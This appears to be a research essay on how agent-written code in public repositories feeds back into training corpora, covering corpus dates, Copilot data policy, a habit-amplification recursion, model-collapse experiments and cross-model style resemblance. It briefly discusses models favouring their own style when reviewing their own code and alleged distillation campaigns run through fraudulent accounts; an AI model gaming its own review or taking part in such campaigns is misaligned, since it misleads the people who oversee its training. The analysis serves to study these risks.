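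The labels for repository code are misleading, however. Nvidia calls it "actual" code, *daVinci-LLM* calls it "real-world" code, and Tu and colleagues call it "natural" code, but these terms describe where the code came from, not who wrote it. An agent-written file that a developer publishes on GitHub counts as real and can receive three epochs, whereas the same file would count as synthetic and receive two if a dataset builder had asked a model for it.

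Deliberately synthetic code also makes up a large part of some corpora. *OctoLong* (2026), a report on training models to handle long inputs, lists 7.2 million samples from code-related sources, of which 1.9 million are synthetic code and 2.3 million are discussions from GitHub issues and pull requests.

### How old the code is

Public code can reach a model within months, but open corpora remain in use for years.

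| Source of code | Newest code | Where it appeared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v2 | September 2023 | StarCoder2, February 2024 | 5 months |
| UltraData-Code | October 2025 | The corpus itself, October 2026 | 12 months |
| The Stack v2 | September 2023 | *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, April 2026 | 31 months |
| The Stack v2 | September 2023 | *OctoLong*, August 2026 | 35 months |

The September 2023 snapshot predates the coding agents whose traces Robbes and colleagues counted. It may contain answers that programmers copied from ChatGPT, but its agent-written share must be close to zero. Much of the code used to train a 2026 model can therefore predate agents, even though agents now open a large share of pull requests. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* also used a separate collection of GitHub code, which may be newer. In such a mixture, the agent-written share depends mainly on how heavily the model's developers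 weight the most recent crawl.

### Pull requests as training data

The Stack v3 leaves out issues and pull requests, but other datasets include them. Lozhkov and colleagues started with about 300 million pull requests and ended with 3.3 million, which supplied about 2% of the tokens for their largest model. They kept only pull requests that reviewers had approved or merged. They also limited how many came from one repository, so a project with more than 1,000 suitable pull requests contributed about 100. That limit would keep an agent from dominating the data by opening thousands of pull requests in one project.

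The team also removed pull requests that bots had opened. In 2023, many of these were routine updates to the libraries a project uses. The same rule would miss most agents' pull requests today, because they come mainly from developers' own accounts. Lozhkov and colleagues then replaced all usernames with numbers, so the names in the training data do not show whether an agent or a person wrote a comment.

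Some post-training replays repositories at past commits, as Chopra notes, and pull requests can supply the exercises. A builder restores a repository to its state before a change, gives the model a description of the problem and runs the project's tests on the model's solution. The effect of agent-written code depends on how the builder uses it:

- In fine-tuning, the model may learn to imitate the accepted change. If an agent wrote that change, its habits become part of the example.
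- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solution, and the tests determine the reward. An agent's influence then comes through the tests it wrote.

If filedrop's agent wrote tests that never request `../../etc/passwd`, a solution with the unsafe check would pass them all. Filedrop has no pull requests, but a builder could create the same exercise from its commits.

### Session logs and Copilot data

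A session log records a developer's prompts and the agent's commands, edits and mistakes. It can teach a model how an agent works, whereas a finished file shows only the result. Logs published in a repository are subject to the same rules as other files. The Stack v3 and UltraData-Code both exclude JSON files of more than 512 lines, which removes long logs in that format, but the same session saved as Markdown could stay. Neither corpus has a separate category for session logs, so their volume is unknown.

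GitHub can also train models on coding sessions that developers never publish. The policy announced in its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allows it, from 24 April 2026, to train on interactions with its coding assistant, Copilot, unless the user opts out. The policy covers the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans. The announcement lists inputs, outputs, code snippets and the surrounding context. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* adds filenames, repository structures and feedback, and reports that GitHub can share the data with Microsoft but not with other AI model providers.

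The policy does not cover Copilot Business and Enterprise. Students and teachers with free Pro accounts are also exempt (heise online, *Only with opt-out*), and earlier opt-outs remain valid (Help Net Security, *GitHub jumps on the bandwagon and will use your data*). Much professional work at companies therefore stays out of the data, while individual developers on ordinary plans are included by default.

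If filedrop's owner had used Copilot Pro without opting out, GitHub could have trained on the session even if the project had stayed private. The data might also show whether the owner accepted each suggestion. Training on that information could discourage habits that developers notice and dislike, but it would do little about the path check, which the owner accepted without seeing the flaw. According to The Decoder, GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, says that models trained on data from Microsoft employees had more of their suggestions accepted, but this doesn't show that the suggestions were more secure.

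This private route is separate from the training channel, but if a later Copilot model also wrote `handle_` functions, it would be hard to tell which of the two was the cause.

### What developers disclose

Model developers disclose very little about how much of their training code is AI-written. Neither OpenAI's public summary for GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 gives the proportion of crawled code written by AI, or by coding agents specifically.

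The open corpora provide much more detail about their files but no such figure either. Hugging Face says the code in The Stack v3 was produced by GitHub users whose repositories were public at the time. That correctly describes who published the code, but it does not distinguish developers who wrote a file from those who uploaded an agent's work.

Outsiders could estimate r for The Stack v3, because Hugging Face publishes both the training set and the full corpus from before the quality filters, with near-duplicates included. They could trace agents' files through Git, then compare how often those files and others reach the training set. They cannot do the same for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its corpus.

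## What repeated training does to a habit

Once agent-written code has passed data selection, a habit such as filedrop's unsafe path check can spread or die out over successive generations of models. A simple recursion with invented numbers illustrates both outcomes.

### A simple recursion

In generation t, let p(t) be the fraction of agent-written file-sharing services that contain the unsafe check, and let b be the same fraction for services that people write. If the agent share is α, the check appears in a fraction αp(t) + (1 − α)b of the services in the corpus. The next model writes it κ times as often, where κ is the amplification factor:

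p(t+1) = min(1, κ[αp(t) + (1 − α)b]).

The minimum only keeps the rate from going above 100%. Suppose people write the check in 10% of their services and the first agents write it in 30%:

| Generation | α = 0.4, κ = 1 | α = 0.4, κ = 1.5 | α = 0.7, κ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 27% | 36% |
| 2 | 13.2% | 25.2% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 11.3% | 24.1% | 48.9% |
| In the long run | 10% | 22.5% | 100% |

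To find the long-run level, set p(t+1) and p(t) to the same value p* and solve:

p* = κ(1 − α)b / (1 − κα).

This fixed point exists when κα is below 1 and the result is at most 1. The distance between the habit's rate and p* shrinks by a factor of κα each generation, so the starting rate eventually stops mattering. With α = 0.4 and κ = 1.5, agents that began at 5% would also end up at 22.5%.

In the last column, κα is 1.05. Each new rate is 1.05 times the previous one plus 4.5 percentage points from the human-written code, so the rate keeps climbing and reaches 100% in the tenth generation. A habit can also take over when κα is slightly below 1, because the formula for p* can give more than 100%. A habit takes over exactly when κ[α + (1 − α)b] ≥ 1. For this habit, κ must be at least 2.17 at an agent share of 40%, but only 1.37 at 70%.

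If κ is 1, the habit returns to the human rate at any agent share below 100%, but more slowly when the share is high. The habit stays permanently more common than in human code if κ is above 1, and less common if κ is below 1. With α = 0.4 and κ = 0.5, the check would settle at 3.75%.

Some habits have no human source, such as a stock phrase that only one agent puts in its comments. For these habits, b is zero, and the habit dies out unless κα is at least 1. At an agent share of 40%, a model would have to write the phrase 2.5 times as often as it appears in the training corpus to keep it from dying out.

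### What raises or lowers the amplification factor

The value of κ depends partly on how software picks each token from the model's probabilities. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) give the example of photos of female health workers, two thirds labelled "nurse" and one third "doctor", with nothing in the photos to tell them apart. A model that always gives the most probable label labels every photo "nurse", so κ is 1.5 for "nurse" and zero for "doctor". A model that picks labels at random in proportion to their probabilities keeps the original proportions, so κ is 1 for both.

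The same would happen with filedrop's check. A model that always chose the most probable code would write the check every time if 60% of comparable services in the corpus contained it, and never if 40% did. The recursion's constant κ is therefore a simplification, because κ can change as a habit becomes more or less common.

Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on this kind of feedback. In their set-up, people add m new examples in each round and the current model adds k, and all earlier examples stay in the dataset. If training never moves a rate by more than δ away from the rate in the training data, the model's rate stays within

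δ(m + k)/m = δ/(1 − α)

of the original human rate, where α is the model's share of the new examples. With a δ of 5 percentage points, the limit is 8.3 points at α = 0.4 and 16.7 points at α = 0.7. There is no sudden takeover here, because δ caps the error at a fixed number of points. In the recursion, κ multiplies the rate, so the error grows with the habit. A κ of 1.5 can move a rate by as much as 33 points in one generation, and at α = 0.7 the limit is then above 100 points and rules nothing out.

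In one set of experiments, gender bias grew when an image-labelling model trained on its own labels, and toxicity and repetition grew when a text model trained on its own output. The text model was much more stable when it sampled at random than when it used beam search, which follows a few of the most probable continuations.

Post-training can raise or lower κ. Reinforcement learning with tests that request `../../etc/passwd` could bring κ for the unsafe check close to zero, no matter how common the check is in the corpus. A scoring rule that rewards long comments would probably make filedrop's four-line comments more common.

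Developers have a similar effect when they choose what to publish. Song and colleagues cite a result by Ferbach and colleagues that retraining a model on its own outputs, selected by a measure of preference, gradually optimises the model for that preference. Habits that developers notice and like could therefore become more common with every cycle.

### What the recursion leaves out

The recursion keeps α and b constant, but the agent share of recent code has been rising, which could push a habit past the takeover threshold after several generations of decline. If developers also learn the unsafe check from agent-written code, b rises too, and human-written code lowers the rate less.

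The agent share is measured in tokens, but the recursion should use the agents' share of the places where the habit could occur. Agents might write 10% of all tokens in a corpus but 90% of the examples for a new web framework. For habits in that framework, even a κ of 1.12 would be enough for growth without a fixed point.

Agents from different companies can also have different habits. Suppose four companies' agents each write a quarter of the agent code. One company's agents use the unsafe check in 30% of services and the others match the human rate of 10%, so the average for agents is 15%. With α = 0.4 and κ = 1, all four companies' next models would use the unsafe check in 12% of services. The first company's models would improve, the other three companies' models would get slightly worse, and the four companies' models would become more alike.

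A real corpus also contains code from all earlier generations of agents, which slows the changes. In the first column of the table, the second generation's rate would be 15.6% rather than 13.2% if the corpus contained equal amounts of code from generations 0 and 1. The long-run level would stay the same.

### Model collapse

The recursion treats every rate as exact, but a model learns from a finite sample. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed how this can permanently remove rare patterns. If a pattern occurs in one of every 10,000 functions, a random sample of 10,000 functions will miss it 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample that misses it can't learn the pattern, and neither can any later model trained only on the first model's output.

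The team calls this loss of rare patterns early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output has little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. The team attributes collapse mainly to finite samples, but also to errors that arise because models cannot represent the data perfectly and training does not find the best possible weights.

Sampling error changes the rate of a common habit slowly. Suppose each model trains only on its predecessor's output, with a κ of 1. The habit's expected rate stays the same, but chance shifts the actual rate slightly in each generation until the habit is either universal or gone. A habit that starts at 30% has a 30% chance of becoming universal, but with a sample of a million examples, its rate typically moves by only about 0.05 percentage points in one generation. Chance alone is therefore a threat mainly to rare patterns. A κ consistently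 above or below 1 would change the rate of a habit as common as the unsafe check much faster.

Shumailov and colleagues tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. Fine-tuning on the original text lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. The team then had the model continue each passage, fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance deteriorated only slightly.

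The later models wrote more text that was highly probable under the first model, along with a few passages that the first model would never have produced. The team generated all this text with beam search, which favours probable continuations, so the decoding method may have contributed to the increase in highly probable text.

### Keeping the older data

In most early experiments on model collapse, each generation's output replaced the previous training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that training sets usually grow instead, as new model output is added to older text. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. After each generation, they sampled a new dataset of the same size from the model and either replaced the old data with it or added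 it to the existing set.

Replacement increased test error for every model the team tried, but when the data accumulated, the error stayed the same or fell. The larger size of the accumulated datasets explains only part of the difference, because performance still got worse, though more slowly, when the team generated an equally large dataset purely from the latest model. Under replacement, the error also rose faster when the team sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable tokens more often.

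A calculation with linear regression shows why the older data helps. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of new error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulates, the output of generation i makes up only 1/i of the dataset, and its contribution to the squared error is proportional to 1/i². The sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

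never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error has an upper limit. With an equally large but purely synthetic dataset, the contributions shrink only as 1/i, and their sum grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of generations. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) also reports a logarithmic decline in experiments over ten generations, although ten generations are too few to distinguish very slow growth from a process that eventually levels off.

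Accumulation worked less well in the team's experiment with an image generator. The error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost minor details such as glasses.

A limit on average error also doesn't prevent a particular habit from spreading. The regression calculation assumes that errors have no systematic direction, whereas a κ above 1 pushes every generation the same way. Suppose the original human code contains a habit 10% of the time, κ is 1.5, and nobody adds fresh human code. If each model's output replaces the earlier training data, the sixth model would show the habit 100% of the time. If the outputs instead accumulate beside the original code in equal amounts, the habit spreads much more slowly, but the tenth model still shows it 37% of the time and the rate keeps rising without settling at a stable level.

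New human data is more effective because it keeps α below a fixed value as the corpus grows. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which regularly adding new real data prevented collapse. Song and colleagues cite a proof by Suresh and colleagues that keeping any fixed fraction of real data in each generation limits how far a model can drift. New human data also contains information that a model can't get by sampling its own output. In fine-tuning experiments on mathematics and physics, *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) found that a new real question improved a model more than another generated answer to an old question.

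### Five rounds on a model's own code

The experiments above used stories, Wikipedia text and images. Code differs because a computer can check some of it automatically, which could keep bad output from reaching the next generation. To test this, Song and colleagues fine-tuned four open code models on their own programs for five rounds. In every round, the current model wrote Python programs for a fixed set of prompts, a review rule selected 5,000 of them, and the team trained the model on this selection for 3,000 steps. It compared five rules:

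- **No review** accepts every program.
- **Compilation** accepts a program if Python's `compile()` function can process it, which checks the syntax without running the program.
- **Length and repetition** accepts programs of at least 50 tokens that do not repeat themselves too much.
- **Own perplexity** has the model write 20,000 programs and keeps the quarter that the model itself finds most predictable.
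- **Self-scoring** also starts with 20,000 programs. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to the words "good" and "bad" as a verdict on each program, and keeps the quarter with the best scores.

The team tested the models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short programming problems with automatic tests. These are the percentages of problems that each model solved before the first round and after the fifth:

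| Model and test | Before | No review | Compilation | Length and repetition | Own perplexity | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | **10.4** |
| StarCoder2 3B, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | **12.2** |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | **12.2** |
| Code Llama 7B, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | **17.1** | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
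| SantaCoder 1.1B, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | **6.9** | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2 3B, MBPP+ | 49.2 | **17.2** | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | **12.7** | 9.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Code Llama 7B, MBPP+ | 38.8 | **21.4** | 9.0 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, and bold marks the best result after five rounds.

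Every combination ended well below its starting point. The decline was steeper on harder competition problems, where Qwen2.5-Coder solved 23.8% at the start and less than 1% after five rounds under every rule.

Much of the damage occurred in the first round. Without review, that round alone caused 81% of SantaCoder's total loss on HumanEval+, 68% of Code Llama's, 64% of StarCoder2's and 33% of Qwen2.5-Coder's. Model collapse is supposed to build up over generations, whereas a large loss in the first round could also come from the fine-tuning itself. Thousands of training steps on only 5,000 short programs can make a model worse at other tasks, whoever wrote the programs. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed to train the same models in the same way on human-written programs, and it reports no such comparison.

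### Compilation checks against self-review

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training in such a loop requires checks from outside the model, because a model that reviews its own code will come to approve its own mistakes. Their scores do not clearly support this. Self-scoring had the best final HumanEval+ result for three of the four models. On MBPP+ it was never the best rule, and it was the worst for StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder. But StarCoder2 and Code Llama scored highest on MBPP+ with no review, not with external checks.

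The differences are also small. On HumanEval+'s 164 problems, self-scoring beat the next-best rule by four problems for SantaCoder, three for StarCoder2 and four for Qwen2.5-Coder, and compilation led by two for Code Llama. The team says it averaged 200 attempts per problem, but every HumanEval+ score it reports corresponds to a whole number of solved problems. Averages of 200 attempts would almost never all do that, so the scores probably come from one attempt per problem. If so, chance could easily move a result by three or four problems.

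In a further test, the team took the compilation check for Qwen2.5-Coder and reversed some of its decisions at random. With no reversals, the model kept 23.0% of its original score on HumanEval, an easier version of HumanEval+. It kept only 4.1% when 5% of decisions were reversed, but 25.7% when 20% were reversed. Reversing a fifth of the decisions should not improve the result, so the most likely explanation is that results vary a lot between training runs. The team ran each setting only once.

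The clearest advantage of the compilation check was that more of the programs it accepted executed. For Qwen2.5-Coder in the fifth round, the team reports that 89.8% of accepted programs executed with the check, compared with 33.4% without review and 32.0% with self-review. These figures overstate how well the programs worked. A more detailed analysis of 500 programs counted a program as successful even if it stopped because it could not import a library. With the compilation check, 88.2% passed in the first round under this definition, but only 12.0% ran without any error.

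The argument against self-review also rests on a proof that if a reviewer gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write, the model trains on the same mix of programs as it would without review. The proof is correct, but the experiment doesn't show this happening. The paper claims that acceptance scores rose under self-scoring while correctness fell, but the round-by-round tables don't include those scores, and the acceptance rate cannot rise because the rule always accepts exactly a quarter of the programs. Acceptance by the perplexity rule did rise for SantaCoder, from 16.7% to 23.5%, which is hard to interpret because that rule is also supposed to keep a fixed quarter.

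Review can change how common a habit is even when it doesn't change test scores. Suppose a reviewer accepts programs with a habit s times as often as programs without it. The formula for the agent share after data selection then gives the habit's share of the accepted programs, with s in place of r. For filedrop's path check, compilation has an s of 1, because the safe and unsafe versions both compile. A training loop could therefore reject every program with a syntax error and still leave the flaw as common as before. A test that requests `../../etc/passwd` would reject every unsafe version, so its s would be zero.

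Self-review could have an s above 1 for the model's own habits, since language models tend to rate their own style highly. With an s of 2, a habit would rise from 30% to 46% in one round. In a closed loop where the model otherwise reproduces its training data, it would reach 93% after five rounds. Such a rise would be a problem even if the model's test scores stayed the same.

The danger comes from a reviewer that changes along with the model it reviews. A separate AI reviewer with fixed weights would count as an external check under the paper's definitions. The team shows mathematically that AI review works nearly as well as a good external check if the two give similar scores, but it did not test a separate reviewer. Its experiment also does not cover the more realistic case in which one company's agent reviews code that another company's agent wrote.

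### Ten generations of Python

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment that ran for longer. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 50,000 Python samples. That model then generated a dataset of the same size to train the next one, and the team repeated this for ten generations without reusing any of the original samples.

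The team measured the perplexity of each generation's programs using the first model in the chain, which was fine-tuned on the original samples. Both the average and the spread increased over the generations, so later programs were generally harder to predict with that model and varied more in how predictable they were. In the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, most of the later text became more predictable instead. The two experiments generated text in different ways, which may explain the contrasting results, but neither tested this.

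Higher perplexity does not necessarily mean worse code, since an unusual program can be correct and a familiar-looking one can contain filedrop's path check. Evertz and colleagues did not run the generated programs, so their result shows only that the output drifted away from the original data. This is weaker evidence of harm than the falling test scores that Song and colleagues found.

Models wrote even the "original" data in two of these experiments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories dataset, and StarCoder2 generated the 50,000 Python samples, which an automatic filter checked by running them. One generation of selected model output can evidently be good enough to train on. The damage in these experiments came from repeating the process without adding anything new.

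### How closely the experiments resemble a real corpus

Both code experiments set α to 1 in the recursion, since the models trained only on model output after the start. Real crawls are a milder case because they also contain years of human-written code. Companies also usually pretrain a new model on the whole corpus, rather than fine-tuning a released model on 5,000 of its own programs.

How much human data would be enough is less clear. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a theoretical thesis, claims that even 1% of real data changes the outcome qualitatively. Song and colleagues added 5% of fresh, verified data to their loop, and after five rounds the model kept 18.0% of its original score. It kept 24.7% under the same filter without the fresh data, and 36.4% with neither the filter nor the fresh data. Since these were also single runs, the order of the three results means little, but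 5% did not prevent the decline. The mathematical results imply that the damage has a limit, but a model can lose most of its ability before reaching it.

Another difference is model size. The largest model, Code Llama, had 7 billion parameters, and most had far fewer. Code Llama kept more of its MBPP+ score without review than the others, which might suggest that larger models are more robust, but it also differs from them in training data and design. Evertz and colleagues themselves list generalising from small models to large ones as a common mistake in security research.

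Public code also contains information from outside the model. Even code written entirely by an agent can reflect the new tasks developers bring, the real data they run it on and the errors they fix. The closed-loop experiments lacked this information because the prompts stayed the same and nobody corrected the programs. A general collapse of code quality is therefore much less likely in practice than in the laboratory.

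It offers less protection against a habit like the unsafe path check. Filedrop works, its owner has no reason to change it, and the flaw doesn't affect the kinds of test scores the experiments measured. None of these experiments tracked how often a particular coding habit appeared from one generation to the next, so they provide no estimate of κ for any coding habit.

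## Coding conventions passed between model generations

To trace coding conventions from one model to the next, researchers first need ones that agents follow more often than people do. They have measured differences in naming, testing and choice of programming language, but most of these differences have several possible causes.

### Names

Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, examined the names of functions, parameters and variables in public repositories created in September 2025. They searched commit messages for five names, including "Claude" and "Copilot", and compared repositories with and without a match. Each group had 734 to 1,773 repositories per programming language.

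Names were longer in the repositories with a match, in all six languages. Function names averaged 16.0 characters instead of 13.7 in Python, 14.5 instead of 11.8 in Java, and 16.5 instead of 12.7 in Rust. These repositories also kept more closely to their language's usual format, which is either snake_case (`read_file`) or camelCase (`readFile`):

| Language | Usual format | Function names in that format, with a match | Without a match |
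|---|---|---|---|
| Python | snake_case | 80.2% | 73.2% |
| Rust | snake_case | 77.9% | 66.0% |
| TypeScript | camelCase | 74.4% | 60.9% |
| Java | camelCase | 85.6% | 77.8% |
| Go | camelCase | 93.8% | 88.6% |
| JavaScript | camelCase | 84.0% | 81.0% |

Agents may therefore make existing conventions more uniform instead of introducing their own. That would happen if the amplification factor for the most common format were above 1. That factor can't be calculated from the table because both groups mix human-written and agent-written code.

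A match doesn't prove that an agent wrote anything, since a developer may mention Claude when the program uses Claude. Tamura and Tsugawa also collected the code a year after the repositories began. Projects without a match may have started using agents by then, which would make the two groups look more alike than human and agent-written code are.

### Tests

In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) analysed 1,254,878 commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories that contained files for Claude Code, Copilot or Cursor. Of the 48,563 agent commits, 23% added or changed test files, compared with 13% of the other commits.

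They also counted mocks, which replace parts of a program that a test would otherwise depend on. A test of filedrop, for example, could use a mock file system with no real files in it. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. The study's abstract presents these figures as shares of all commits, but by the study's own counts, mocks were added in 8.1% of all agent commits and 3.4% of all other commits.

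The gap is smaller within individual projects. In 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 27% for agents and 24% for others. Cliff's delta, the chance that a value from one group exceeds a value from the other minus the chance of the reverse, was 0.002. In 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the medians were 36% and 28%, and the delta was 0.252, which counts as a small effect. Part of the overall gap therefore comes from the kind of project that uses agents.

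Commit size may explain some of the rest. A larger commit has more room for a test file or a new mock, and Robbes and colleagues found that the median agent-assisted commit in older projects added three times as many lines as the median human one. Similarly, according to @IT, 87% of pull requests that agents started changed several files, compared with 79% of the others. Instructions also matter, since a line such as "run the tests before every commit" in filedrop's AGENTS.md could lead an agent to write more tests, whatever its model learned in training.

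The share of test commits with mocks was nearly the same for Claude (34%), Copilot (36%) and Cursor (37%). Copilot users can choose models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so the agent's name doesn't show whose model wrote the tests. The similar shares may therefore not reflect convergence between companies.

### Languages and libraries

According to @IT, TypeScript is more common in repositories that show signs of agent use. The gap is almost as wide among repositories created before 2026 (27% against 17%) as among newer ones. Developers probably chose the language of most of these older projects before they used an agent. If so, the gap mainly reflects which projects adopt agents, rather than a tendency of agents to choose TypeScript.

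TypeScript also has advantages unrelated to a model's habits. GitHub noted in 2025 that nearly every major framework for building web interfaces now sets up new projects in TypeScript by default. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* adds that declared types give a model clearer constraints and help it write more reliable code.

Wang and colleagues, cited by Tamura and Tsugawa, found stylistic differences between human code and the output of five language models in areas including error handling. The figures above don't cover library choice or comments, so it is unclear whether filedrop's four-line comments are typical of agents.

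### Changes in public code since 2022

Public code has changed in the direction these differences would suggest. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 20,000 GitHub repositories linked to research papers, found that the proportion of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025.

Naming has also become less varied. Tamura and Tsugawa described each repository with 27 measurements, such as average name length, and calculated the average distance between repositories from the same quarter. In Python, this distance fell by 19.7% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. It was also lower in the most recent quarters for the other five languages, although the declines began at different times.

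Only 4.0% of the eligible Python repositories from September 2025 had a commit message that matched the search, too few to explain the decline on their own. Many more projects may have used AI without mentioning it, or developers may have adopted the same templates and formatting tools.

Even if AI caused the whole change in public code, that would not show that conventions pass from one model to the next. If a model tends to use snake_case and a million developers publish its code, snake_case becomes more common in public code even if no later model trains on it. Evidence of transmission has to come from the later models themselves.

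### Models that use another developer's name

*Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models gave answers naming another company as their developer, most often OpenAI. An obvious explanation is that these models were trained on another model's answers, from either public text or private data.

But a wrong name is weak evidence for either route. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) cites Google's Gemini-Pro, which called itself Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when users asked in Chinese. In another case, the Chinese company iFlytek's Spark model sent a user to an OpenAI developer page. iFlytek attributed the similarities to a common dataset that included such links.

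*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) points out that models can also make up an answer about their identity. Conversely, Phi-4's developers openly trained it on GPT output, yet it did not have the highest score on that study's identity test, possibly because they had curated the training data about its identity. A developer can remove another model's name from the training data without removing its coding habits.

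Commit trailers are even harder to interpret because agent software often adds them. Claude Code, for instance, fills in the name of the model that made the commit, as VelvetShark's *How to stop Claude Code from adding itself as co-author and contributor* explains. Changing a setting can therefore make a name appear or disappear even if the model stays the same.

A model can also copy a commit trailer from the project it is working on. In *Cloud Agent co-author hook can be preempted by AI-hallucinated Co-authored-by trailer*, ypark, a user of the agent Cursor, described a repository in which many earlier commits named one developer as co-author. When another developer started a task, the agent imitated those commits and credited the first developer. A model from any company might similarly sign as Claude in a repository full of Claude's commits. If it did so in an empty repository, with no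 instruction about signatures, that would be stronger evidence that it learned the signature in training.

### When one model writes like another

A model's style is harder to edit out than its name. For *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models to identify who had written each text. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for at least 97% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies' models still have distinct styles, at least in prose. Wang and colleagues found that code from different models was relatively similar, perhaps because programming languages leave less room for variation.

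The same three models attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, to Claude. They may have defaulted to the most familiar company because they could not identify the newer models. To check this, Desai and colleagues examined the reasons given for the attributions. For most openly available models mistaken for Claude, the reasons included few of Claude's typical traits. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, they included more, such as dry wit, which was much rarer in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift, so the resemblance is probably real.

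One possible cause is distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Three US agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, later issued a joint advisory on such campaigns. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, the agencies said Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, targeting software engineering among other skills.

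The distillation is alleged, but it would explain why Kimi came to resemble one company's model so suddenly. Public text contains the output of many companies' models, so training on a newer crawl should make a model's style resemble several of them at once.

The prose results may be weak evidence about code, however. Just Security reports that MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the alleged exchanges and targeted agentic coding and tool use. The detectors attributed most of the MiniMax texts to GPT, not Claude. MiniMax may have copied Claude's coding habits without its prose style, or the detectors may have missed the resemblance. An American advisory also accuses MiniMax of distilling GPT-5.

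Three other explanations could make models' code alike without any transfer from one model to another:

- **Shared human sources.** Developers train on many of the same repositories and style guides. StarCoder2, JoyAI-LLM Flash and OctoLong all used The Stack v2, for example. A convention that was already common before language models wrote much code is therefore poor evidence that one model learned from another.
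- **Similar post-training.** Companies may reward the same things, such as passing tests or clear explanations. If a habit appears only after post-training, the pretraining corpus is a less likely cause, although post-training can also bring out something the model learned earlier.
- **Agent software.** Instructions about style can make different models write alike. Researchers can check this by running the models without the agent.

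### An experiment that could separate the causes

The best marker would be a convention that serves no purpose and began on a known date. Suppose one agent starts to call every temporary folder `tmp_basket`, a name that is rare in older code. Researchers could then search code from before that date to rule out shared human sources.

Researchers could build two training corpora from the same files, one that keeps `tmp_basket` and one in which a script replaces it with names that people commonly use. They would train several models on each corpus, since results from single runs can vary widely. They would then ask every model for programs that need a temporary folder, starting each model in an empty folder without agent software or an instruction file.

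If 4% of temporary folders in the first corpus had the name, and models trained on that corpus used the name 6% of the time, the amplification factor would be 1.5. Models trained on the second corpus should almost never use the name. The team could repeat the test with other starting frequencies to find out whether the factor changes as a habit becomes more common. It could then give both groups of models identical post-training and measure again.

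To study distillation, the team could take models trained on the corpus without the name and fine-tune them on the agent's unpublished answers. This would show how strongly distillation can transfer the same convention. Training runs by Tu and colleagues with a 1-billion-parameter model suggest that small models would be affordable, but larger ones might behave differently.

The training corpora of commercial models are secret, but the marker's origin could help show whether a competitor's model learned from public code or from another model's direct answers. If the instruction to write `tmp_basket` is in the agent's software rather than the model's weights, the name would appear in code that users publish but not in answers from the model without that software. A competitor's model could then pick up the name from public code but not from direct answers. The method would fail if the competitor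 had also collected sessions from the agent itself.

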